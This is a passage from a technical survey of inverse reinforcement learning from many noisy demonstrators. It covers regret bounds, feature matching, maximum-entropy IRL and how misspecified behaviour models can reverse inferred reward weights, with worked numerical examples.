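| Noise level σ | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected regret | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.0004 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 0.109 | 0.45 |
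| 0.5 | 75% | 0.189 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 87% | 0.218 | 2.26 |

The linear bound is about 250 times the true loss at σ = 0.05 and about ten times at σ = 1, where it is useless because it exceeds 0.25, the most reward any choice can lose. An agent that could average 100 independent estimates with σ = 1 would reduce its noise level to 0.1 and its chance of a wrong choice from 87% to 12%. Averaging 400 would reduce that chance to 0.2%.

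Even with only three options, losses can be proportional to σ if the gap between the options shrinks along with the noise. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.11, about 46% of teachers choose wrongly and the expected regret is 0.051. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.011, the figures are about 44% and 0.0048. Each mistake loses less reward, but mistakes are almost as common. A guarantee for every task at a given noise level has to allow for such cases, while the exponential rate applies to a single task with a known margin.

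### The same loss in optimisation

Operations researchers study the same loss under other names. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the connection, which is that finding the best policy is a linear programme, where one maximises a linear function over a polytope. An agent with noisy weights solves a linear programme with the wrong coefficients.

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) considers systems that predict costs and then choose the decision with the lowest predicted cost. For example, a delivery service might predict the travel time on each road and use the predictions to choose a route. The paper defines the loss of a prediction as the true cost of the resulting decision minus the lowest possible true cost. This is the regret defined earlier, with costs in place of rewards and decisions in place of feature expectations.

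They use a choice between two roads to show how poorly prediction error can measure this loss. Twenty observations relate the cost of each road to one measured quantity, x, and the relationship is curved. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross far from the point where the cheaper road changes, so they lead to the wrong road for every x between those two points. Another pair of lines fits the data very poorly but crosses at nearly the right point, between 0.8 and 0.9, and leads to the cheaper road for every observation.

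This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps. In the three-option example, the regret of an estimate (1, w₂) is zero at w₂ = 0.801 and 0.25 at w₂ = 0.799. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore propose a substitute, the SPO+ loss, which is convex and never smaller than the regret. In terms of weights, it equals the largest value of

(w* + 2η)·(μ(π) − μ(π*))

over all policies π. This is the amount by which some policy would beat the best one if the error were twice as large. The regret inequality explains why it is an upper bound. For the policy π_η that the agent actually follows, the expression equals 2η·(μ(π_η) − μ(π*)) minus the regret, and the first of these terms is at least twice the regret. For the estimate (1.13, 0.87), doubling the error gives (1.26, 0.74), under which B beats A by about 0.335, compared with a true regret of 0.25. Training on this loss requires examples in which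 the true costs are known, and a learner who only watches teachers has none.

Hu and colleagues ask whether fitting the predictions to the decisions in this way is better than estimating the costs and then optimising. Their answer depends on how often the best decision is nearly tied with another. They assume that the probability of a gap between zero and any small size s, measured from the best decision to the next best, is at most proportional to s^α. With n observations and a typical parametric model, the regret from estimating and then optimising shrinks as n^(−(1+α)/2). Without any restriction on near-ties, α is 0 and the rate is 1/√n, the same as for the estimation error. They regard α = 1 as typical when conditions vary continuously, which gives a rate of 1/n. If the gap is never below some fixed size, α can be arbitrarily large, which corresponds to the fixed task with a known margin.

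Their simplest example shows where the rate of 1/n comes from. A decision z between −1 and 1 gives a loss of xz, where x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The best decision is −1 when x is positive and 1 when it is negative. An estimate that places the switch at a small positive number θ instead of at zero is wrong only when x lies between 0 and θ. This happens with probability θ/2 and adds θ to the loss on average, so the regret is θ²/2. If the estimation error has variance σ²/n, the expected regret is σ²/(2n). In simulations with up to 2,048 observations, the regret fell approximately as n^(−1.02), compared with n^(−0.67) for a method that chose θ directly by the loss from its decisions.

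The simpler method has this advantage only if its model can represent the true costs. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on routes through a 5 by 5 grid. The simpler method did better when its model was correctly specified, but training on the SPO+ loss did better when the model was linear and the true costs were not. For an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of features, this kind of misspecification corresponds to missing features.

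*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) extends the argument about θ to linear programmes in general. If the true costs vary smoothly from case to case, a prediction error of size ε changes the decision only in cases within about ε of a boundary between two decisions, and each changed decision adds about ε of regret. Expected regret is therefore of order ε². The three-option example behaves the same way if δ varies. When δ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a small noise level σ produces an expected regret of about σ², or 0.0001 at σ = 0.01.

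*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) also bounds expected regret by a multiple of the parameters' mean squared error, but adds a constant. It measures regret against the decision that would have been best if the actual costs had been known. The constant covers the randomness in those costs that no estimate could have predicted.

### Small errors on the data, large losses in use

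The bounds so far depend on the error in the weights. Someone who learns a reward from data usually cannot observe that error, and instead measures how well the learned reward predicts the rewards in the data. A learned reward can predict these well and still lead to a bad choice if the data rarely include the options it gets wrong.

Suppose an agent in the three-option example learns the weights (1.222, 0.778). It values A correctly at 2, but B at 2.25 instead of 1.75 and C at 1.25 instead of 1.75. If 98% of the data concern A and 1% each concern B and C, the root-mean-square error is √(0.02 × 0.5²), or about 0.07. If B and C together make up only 0.02% of the data, it is about 0.007. In both cases the agent chooses B and loses 0.25 in true reward. The error in the weights has length 0.31, about twice the margin, but it adds little to the root-mean-square error because so few of the data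 concern B and C.

Prediction error can also be large without causing any regret, as when a learned reward adds 5 to the true value of every option. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study this for rewards that score several responses to the same prompt. They subtract the average for each prompt before measuring the error, so that only differences between responses count. A small error of this kind guarantees small regret if the data cover the relevant responses well enough. They also compare fitting the scores with fitting the differences between pairs of scores. Fitting differences removes error from any term shared by all responses to a prompt, but with linear rewards it can make the estimates more variable, so neither method is always better.

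*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret, in tasks with many steps, of agents that randomise their actions and use a reward inferred in one environment to act in another. Their regret is at most a constant times the error in the estimated values, averaged over a reference distribution of states and actions. The constant is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). It also grows when the reference distribution has poor coverage of the best policy's states and actions, and when the best policy takes some action with a very small probability.

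*STARC* (2023) defines a family of dataset-independent distances between reward functions. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for small worst-case regret. Computing the distance requires the true reward, so it is more useful for testing a learning method on known tasks than for checking a learned reward when the true one is unknown.

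Worst-case regret can also be a stricter measure than the regret of an agent that optimises fully. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the true loss from any change of policy that the estimated reward ranks as no worse. With estimated weights of (1.2, 1), an agent that optimises fully chooses A and loses nothing. But a policy that chooses A nine times in ten and C otherwise scores 2.15 under those weights, the same as B. Switching from that policy to B would leave the estimated reward unchanged but reduce the true reward from 1.975 to 1.75.

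## Copying the average behaviour of many noisy teachers

A learner who watches many teachers cannot see their weights, but it can average what they did. Feature matching treats the crowd as a single demonstrator. If τ_i is the trajectory of teacher i, meaning the recorded sequence of states and actions, and φ(τ_i) is the discounted total of each feature along it, then in the terms of Noothigattu and colleagues a policy π ε-matches the n demonstrations when

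‖μ(π) − (1/n) Σ φ(τ_i)‖ ≤ ε

They identify two existing algorithms that find such a policy, and prove that its true reward is close to that of the uniform mixture.

### Apprenticeship learning

The inputs to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm are the decision process without its reward, the features, the average feature vector of the demonstrations, and a tolerance ε. It also needs a planner, which is a reinforcement learning routine that returns the best policy for any weights. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

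1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrations beat every policy found so far by the widest gap, t.
2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

The first step is the same problem a support vector machine solves to separate two classes. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, therefore treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every strategy found so far. These weights need not be the demonstrator's real reward. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that keeps one running point. Each round, it projects the demonstrations' average onto the line between that point and the newest policy's feature expectations. The difference between the average and its projection becomes the next weights.

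The output is a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or a program can compute the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the demonstrations' average. That mixture's feature expectations will be within ε of the average. With d features, a mixture of d + 1 policies is always enough. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that mixing is necessary when there are many teachers, because typically no single deterministic policy matches the average feature expectations of many different policies.

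Of the three teachers in the three-option example, one each chose A, B and C, so their average is about (0.917, 0.917). Suppose the algorithm starts with B. The weights that best separate the average from B are about (−0.68, 0.73), and the best option under them is C. The closest mixture of B and C is their midpoint, (0.875, 0.875), which is 0.059 away from the average. If ε is smaller than that, the algorithm continues with weights (0.71, 0.71), and the planner returns A. An equal mixture of all three options matches the average exactly, so the algorithm stops.

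The last weights point in exactly the direction of the true weights, and the algorithm has found the best option, A. But its mixture chooses A only a third of the time, because the teachers chose it that often. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm would have stopped one round earlier and returned a mixture that never chooses A. A person who inspected the full collection and recognised A as the best option could do better than the teachers, but the demonstrations would not identify A as the best.

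Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends. If some policy could have produced the demonstrations' average, the planner's new policy scores at least as well as the demonstrations under the current weights, so mixing it with the earlier policies brings the learner closer to that average. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most √(d/(d + (1 − γ)²ε²)). This factor is so close to 1 that, with 15 features and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible total for one feature, the upper bound is about 1.8 million rounds.

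In practice the algorithm needs far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style. They then chose a policy for each style by inspection, and every chosen policy reproduced its style, though the match was loose in places. When the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, he was in collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%, but he was in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learned policy only 32%. On their 128-by-128 grid, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

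### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies can match the same average. Suppose the three-option example had a fourth option, D = (0.875, 0.875), halfway between B and C. Choosing A, B and C equally often would give the teachers' average of (0.917, 0.917), and so would choosing A a third of the time and D the rest.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this ambiguity by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability. Any other choice, they argue, could favour some trajectories for reasons that the features do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

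P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(τ_i). The gradient of this objective, per demonstration, is

(average features in the demonstrations) − (features expected under w)

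When the gradient is zero the features match, so maximising the likelihood and matching the features are the same task.

When both weights are zero, each of the four options has probability 1/4 and the expected features are (0.906, 0.906). The teachers' average is slightly higher, so both weights rise. They converge to about (1.62, 1.62), where A has probability 1/3 and the other three options have 2/9 each.

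The inputs are again the decision process, the features and the demonstrations, but the output is one weight vector with one randomised policy rather than a collection of policies. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all would take too long. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to compute the probability of each action in each state, then forwards to compute how often the agent visits each state. These visit counts give the expected features. The algorithm stops when the gradient is small. Noothigattu and colleagues state that if the gradient's length is below ε, the policy matches the demonstrations to within ε plus an allowance for sampling error in the observed features.

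Ziebart and colleagues had already applied the method to trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who had covered more than 100,000 miles. They fitted one set of weights, for 22 features of roads and turns, to all the drivers. On 7,403 test trips, the most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. Pooled weights can therefore predict what drivers do, but the study had no independent standard for how good the drivers' routes were.

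The formula for P(τ) is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues call this step heuristic, and an invented example shows how it can stop the learned policy from matching the demonstrators' average feature total. A safe action yields 0.6 of a single feature, and a gamble yields 0 or 2 with equal chances. Demonstrators who gamble 70% of the time collect 0.88 on average. The formula gives an expected total of 0.88 at a weight of about 0.143, but only because it raises the probability of the gamble yielding 2 from 50% to 57%. The policy it produces gambles 52% of the time and would actually collect 0.81 on average.

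Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced a remedy, which Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed further. It replaces the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as

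H(π) = E[−Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)]

Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

The task is now to maximise H(π) over policies whose feature expectations, under the real transition probabilities, equal the demonstrations' average. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers that penalise any mismatch in the features. Gleave and Toyer describe a procedure that alternates between computing the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy for the current weights and taking one gradient step on the weights, until the weights converge. In the gambling case, the odds of gambling are now e^(0.4w), where w is the weight and 0.4 is the difference in expected features. When w is about 2.12,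 the policy gambles 70% of the time and actually collects 0.88.

The method is still used. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents, matching long-run averages of the features instead of discounted totals.

### How close the copy comes to the teachers' average

Theorem 3.2 in Noothigattu and colleagues' paper applies to any method that matches features. It uses the same limits on features and weights as the regret bound, and each of n teachers supplies one trajectory of L steps. If p is the acceptable probability of failure and

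n ≥ 72 d ln(2/p) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) and L ≥ log_{1/γ}(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε))

then, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy that matches the demonstrations to within ε/3 has a true reward within ε of the uniform mixture's.

The proof allows ε/3 for each of three errors:

- **Imperfect matching.** The policy's feature expectations are within ε/3 of the demonstrations' average, so the true rewards differ by at most ε/3, for the same reason as with a single expert.
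- **Cutting trajectories short.** Everything after step L is worth at most γ^L√d/(1 − γ), and the condition on L keeps this below ε/3.
- **Chance in the environment.** Even an endless trajectory is only one sample of what a teacher's policy might produce. The resulting error in true reward is zero on average and at most 2√d/(1 − γ) for any teacher. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray, shows that the average error exceeds ε/3 with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²(1 − γ)²/(72d)). The condition on n makes this at most p.

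With 10 features, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and p = 0.05, the theorem requires 72 × 10 × 3.69/0.0025, or about 1.06 million, teachers and 103 steps from each. A tolerance of ε = 1 is fairly strict here, because rewards can be as high as √10/0.05, or about 63. Halving ε to 0.5 would raise the number of teachers to 4.25 million but the number of steps from each to only 116.

The required n could be four times smaller. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as though each teacher's error had a range of 4√d/(1 − γ). But a teacher's expected reward is fixed, so the error varies only as much as the reward of a trajectory, which has a range of 2√d/(1 − γ). With this narrower range, about 266,000 teachers are enough.

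The proof does not depend on the noise in the teachers' weights, and the theorem holds for any fixed set of weight vectors, however different. A large n is needed only to average out chance in the environment, so the total number of demonstrations matters rather than the number of teachers. A thousand teachers who each gave 1,063 independent demonstrations would satisfy the same bound. In the three-option example, each choice always has the same outcome, so even three teachers give the features of their uniform mixture exactly.

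Noothigattu and colleagues believe that feature matching combines the teachers much better than the uniform mixture does, because the mixture follows only one teacher on any given run. Expected true reward gives no reason for this preference, since policies with the same feature expectations have the same value. With option D available, a policy that chooses A a third of the time and D otherwise never produces a lopsided result, but it has the same expected reward as choosing A, B and C equally often. Apprenticeship learning also returns a mixture that follows one policy throughout each run.

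### Two gridworld experiments

Noothigattu and colleagues tested apprenticeship learning on two 10-by-10 grid tasks. In both, the agent can move in four directions, a move goes wrong 5% of the time, and γ is 0.95.

In Sailing, each square has ten features drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the true weights come from the same range. The boat has no destination and collects features as it sails. In Grab a Milk, the agent starts in one corner of a room and must reach a bottle of milk in the opposite corner. The room holds sixteen babies, five of them crying. The first feature is 5 for the square with the milk and −1 for each ordinary square. The second indicates whether the square holds a crying baby, whom the agent soothes, and the third whether it holds a quiet baby, whom the agent disturbs. The true weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5).

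For each noise level, the experiment used 50 teachers with Gaussian errors and one 30-step trajectory from each. Results were averaged over 50 repetitions. The learned policy and the uniform mixture earned such similar rewards that their curves almost coincide. The mixture's true reward was as follows:

| Noise level σ | Sailing | Grab a Milk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.27 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 9.84 | 0.39 |

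The reward fell roughly in a straight line up to σ = 1 and levelled off around σ = 10. At that point, the mixture did about as well as a randomly moving agent in Sailing but still much better than one in Grab a Milk, which Noothigattu and colleagues attribute to the structure of the task. A likely reason is that even with extremely noisy weights, about half the teachers give the first feature a positive weight, so they go straight for the milk while a random agent wanders.

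The agreement is much closer than Theorem 3.2 guarantees. With 50 teachers, ten features and p = 0.05, the condition on n holds only when ε is at least about 146, but two policies can differ by at most about 126 when w* has length 1. The tasks also violate the theorem's assumptions, since the milk feature reaches 5 and the Sailing weights typically have a length of about 1.8. Noothigattu and colleagues did not run maximum-entropy IRL because they expected any feature-matching method to earn essentially the same reward.

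### Why more teachers do not remove the loss

More teachers would not have raised these curves, because feature matching reproduces the uniform mixture, whose expected true reward is the same for 50 teachers as for one. Noothigattu and colleagues remark that the mixture's reward concentrates around its mean as the number of teachers n grows. Adding teachers therefore only makes the loss more predictable.

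If the errors in the teachers' weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, averaging the weights of n teachers would reduce the standard deviation of the error in each weight to σ/√n. In the three-option example at σ = 1, averaging 100 teachers' weights would reduce the expected regret from 0.218 to 0.030, whereas matching the teachers' average behaviour leaves it at 0.218 however many teachers there are.

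Averaging the teachers' weights and averaging their behaviour give different results because choosing the best policy is not a linear operation. A teacher with weights (1.5, 0.5) chooses B, and one with weights (0.5, 1.5) chooses C. Their average weights are (1, 1), under which A is best. Their average behaviour is half B and half C, which has a true reward of 1.75, compared with 2 for A. The teachers' errors are opposite, so they cancel when the learner averages the weights, but not when it averages the behaviour, because by then they have changed which policy each teacher chose.

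Noise also tends to favour lopsided policies over balanced ones. For any weights, A is worth w₁ + w₂, while the average value of B and C is 0.875(w₁ + w₂). A is therefore better than that average whenever the weights have a positive sum, which at σ = 1 is true for 92% of teachers. But a teacher compares A with the better of B and C. An error that overvalues one feature makes B or C look attractive, so a teacher chooses A only when the errors leave the weights nearly balanced, which happens for 12.7% of teachers.

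As σ grows, the true weights matter less, and the noised weights become equally likely to point in any direction. Each option's choice share then approaches the fraction of the full circle that its cone covers. At δ = 0.25, A's cone is 12.7° wide, so its share falls towards 3.5%, while B and C approach 48.2% each. A's cone is never wider than 90° at any δ, so its limiting share is at most 25%.

A is at a disadvantage because its corner projects only slightly from the polytope, not because it is balanced. If A were (10, 10), its cone would be about 166° wide, and it would keep about 46% of even the noisiest teachers. A balanced policy's corner often projects only slightly because the policy gives up much of one feature to gain some of another.

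Averaging weights requires an estimate of each person's weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Procaccia and others, 2018) estimates parameters for individual voters and averages them to obtain one model for the whole group. In the 2021 paper, however, a teacher's trajectory shows at best which cone the weights lie in, so the learner has no single weight vector to average for each teacher.

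Averaging the teachers' estimated weights works only if the estimates share a common scale. Multiplying the first teacher's weights by ten, to (15, 5), would not change that teacher's choice of B. But the average with (0.5, 1.5) would become (7.75, 3.25), and an agent acting on it would choose B instead of A.

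## The reward a learner infers from noisy teachers

Feature matching gives a learner the teachers' average behaviour, which is enough if the learner faces the same task again. In a new task, the learner has no behaviour to copy, so it needs the reward behind the teachers' behaviour. With noisy teachers, that reward is much harder to recover than the behaviour. In the three-option example, a standard method copies the teachers perfectly but infers weights with the wrong sign.

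### An average that no weights explain

At σ = 1, 12.7% of teachers choose A, 43.6% choose B, and 43.6% choose C. Their average for each feature is therefore 0.127 × 1 + 0.873 × 0.875 = 0.891. The point (0.891, 0.891) lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, between A and the midpoint of side BC.

Suppose a learner assumes that one perfect teacher produced this average. Under any weights w, its value is

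0.127 w·A + 0.436 w·B + 0.436 w·C

An average in which every term counts equals its highest term only if all the terms are equal. The three options would therefore have to tie, which happens only when the reward weights are all zero. The learner can infer only that the teacher was indifferent.

The argument works for any point inside a polytope of feature expectations. If w is not zero, some other policy lies a little further in the direction of w and so has a higher value. Watching more teachers doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the average, which is still inside the triangle.

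Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces non-zero weights as it runs, but they depend on the policy it starts with. With this average and a small tolerance, its last weights are (0.71, 0.71) if it starts with B, and (−0.78, −0.62) if it starts with A and tries B next.

### How maximum-entropy IRL reverses the weights

Maximum-entropy IRL can explain the teachers' average behavior because it allows for mistakes. It treats all the teachers as one agent who chooses better options exponentially more often. The figures below come from an independent calculation, not a published result.

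Each point of a triangle corresponds to exactly one mixture of the corners, so matching the average features means reproducing the choice shares. The logarithm of the odds of A against B, ln(0.127/0.436) = −1.23, must equal the difference between their values, and the same goes for A against C:

−w₁ + 1.25w₂ = −1.23 and 1.25w₁ − w₂ = −1.23

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two weights are equal. Adding the equations gives 0.25(w₁ + w₂) = −2.46, so both weights are about −4.9, whereas the true weights are both 1.

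The fitted model reproduces the shares of 12.7%, 43.6% and 43.6% exactly, but its weights give A a reward of about −9.9 and B and C about −8.6. An agent that plans with these weights chooses B or C and has a regret of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.218 it would have by copying the teachers. If the agent can also do nothing, with features (0, 0), that option is worth zero under any weights. Zero is higher than the fitted rewards of A, B and C, so the agent does nothing and loses the whole true reward of 2.

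The method wrongly treats noise in the weights as noise in the actions. If the teachers all had the same weights and occasionally made mistakes in choosing, the best option would be the most common choice, and an option that only one in eight chose would be a bad one. Here, A is best under the weights that the teachers' weights scatter around, but few teachers choose it because its cone is narrow.

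Zero weights would give each option a share of one third, so the inferred weights are positive when A's share is above one third and negative when it is below. At δ = 0.25, A's share crosses one third at σ ≈ 0.36.

| Noise level σ | Share choosing A | Each inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 3.8 |
| 0.36 | 33% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | −1.7 |
| 1 | 12.7% | −4.9 |

Below the crossing, inference does better than copying. At σ = 0.2 the inferred weights are too large but point in the right direction, so an agent that plans with them always chooses A, while copying the teachers loses 0.109 in reward. Above the crossing, an agent that plans with the inferred weights always chooses wrongly. Whatever the value of δ, A's share can't stay above 25% at very high noise, so enough noise always reverses the signs of the inferred weights.

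The reversal also depends on which options the teachers had. If they could also have done nothing, about 2% would have chosen that, and the average of each feature would have been about 0.873. Maximum-entropy IRL would then infer weights of about (0.95, 0.95), which are very close to the truth, but the fit would be poor because it would predict that 37% of teachers choose A. Choices between doing nothing and any of A, B and C are strong evidence about whether the features are worth having at all. Choices among A, B and C provide little such evidence, because their features add up to similar totals (2, 1.75 and 1.75).

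### Which wrong models still lead to the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study such errors in general. They define a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a model f, but the data come from another model g. If the true reward is R*, the learner infers a reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*). f is robust to this error if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. In the three-option example, f is the maximum-entropy model, and g maps the true weights to the choice shares of teachers whose own weights are scattered around the true ones.

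"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Under the first standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust exactly when the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. With a single decision, this model is the same as the maximum-entropy model, so the result applies to the choice among the three options. B and C have equal shares, so A is the most common choice exactly when its share exceeds one third. The sign reversal occurs when the condition fails.

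Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong temperature, which sets how strongly value affects choice, and the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in its model of the teacher under either standard. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features changes little, although it can remove some cases where a wrong model does harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the analysis assumes unlimited data, so a real learner also has sampling error.

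### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Equivalence has no degrees, and people never behave exactly as a model predicts. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of human behavior gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

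The first theorem by Hong and colleagues is a negative result for continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, and for whom every observed action was the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the observed actions. In one example, a person with a particular reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

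Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change in any direction. It rules out an action that becomes less popular as a parameter rises and then popular again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The three-option example satisfies this bound and still reverses the signs of the weights. If the true weights are (1, 1), the maximum-entropy model predicts shares of 39%, 30.5% and 30.5%, and the KL divergence of the actual shares from these is about 0.17. Between the true and the inferred weights, the curvature in the direction (1, 1) falls as low as 0.0035. The bound on the squared error is therefore 2 × 0.17/0.0035, or about 99, and the actual squared error is 2 × 5.93², or about 70. The curvature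 is small because the options hardly differ in the sum of their features, so correcting a moderate error in the predicted shares requires a large change in the weights.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In grid tasks, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often a move would go astray, or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, some misjudged the effect of engine power and others had not finished learning. The error in the inferred reward rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. The researchers also trained one policy to imitate ten people they had recorded playing the game, then moved the learner's model gradually from near-optimal play towards that policy. The reward error fell as the model improved. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and pooling the players into one policy removed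 any disagreement about what was worth doing, so the experiment tests a shared bias in behaviour rather than noise in the weights.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. The weights (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) are only 0.028 apart but rank the three options in opposite orders. To avoid this problem, they use a STARC distance. By this measure, no continuous behavioural model guarantees that a small error in the observed policy leads to a small error in the reward. The two sets of weights above suggest why. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses A 33.4% of the time under the first and 33.3% under the second, so a tiny error in the observed share is enough to mistake one set for the other.

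They find the same fragility when the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. Potential shaping with one discount factor doesn't change which behaviour is optimal for an agent that uses that factor, but it can greatly change what is optimal for an agent that uses another. Suppose the street-and-depot robot gets a reward of 900 for moving to the depot, −99 for each step it stays there, −999 for leaving and 0 in the street. At γ = 0.9, this is a shaped version of a reward of 1 for every step begun in the depot, and moving there to stay has a total discounted reward of 9. At γ = 0.91 the total is about −101, so the robot stays in the street. A learner who watches it and assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the depot is worse than the street, although the robot's actual reward makes the depot better at γ = 0.9.

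Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most a multiple of the error in that factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative results because the multiple grows with the largest reward. In the robot's case the bound is about 4,400, too large to be useful. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results might not hold for a narrower class of rewards, if the true reward belongs to it. Restricting the reward to a linear function of a few well-chosen features with limited weights excludes the huge shaping terms in this example.

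Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset merely by preferring the simplest joint explanation. The learner also needs some outside knowledge of the noise.

### Correcting the reward when a new task exposes it

The error in the inferred weights became visible as soon as the agent could choose to do nothing. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) presents a method that learns from such errors. A person brings the same unknown reward to every task, and each task adds a known reward. For a self-driving car, the task might reward parallel parking, while the person also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates the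 best policy and the agent updates its estimate of the unknown reward.

If the agent can design the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the state's reward is larger than that penalty. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

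If someone else chooses the tasks, the agent keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be true and acts as if those at its centre were. After each mistake, it discards half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest new one that contains the rest. With d weights, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is 48 for two weights and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the agent can't avoid making a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The agent may never find the true weights if its errors in them don't cause mistakes on the tasks it meets.

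A person who can show only single trajectories should start each one from the state where the agent erred, because a trajectory from the beginning of the task might never reach that state. The agent then updates only after a batch of mistakes, so that chance events average out.

All these guarantees assume that the person always optimises the same weights, but a different noisy teacher might correct each mistake. At σ = 1, 7.9% of teachers would rather do nothing than choose A, and 43.8% prefer B to A. A demonstration from one of these teachers can make the agent permanently discard the true weights. The method of Kim and colleagues has a similar risk. They prove that each additional demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards under consideration, so if the learner understates one teacher's shortfall and so excludes the true reward, no later teacher can restore it.

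Designing the tasks could still help when teachers are noisy. If the errors are symmetric around zero, a majority of teachers choose the better of any two options, because the errors are as likely to favour one as the other. At σ = 1, about 56% prefer A to B when those are the only choices, although A is the least popular when all three are offered. A learner that asked many teachers to compare each pair would get the right ranking.

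### Rewards that survive a change of environment

A learned reward can also fail because the environment responds differently to the same actions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a "disentangled" reward as a learned reward that has the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of transition probabilities considered. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard behavioural models guarantees this from behaviour in one environment, even when the model is correct; only a change in the starting state is always safe.

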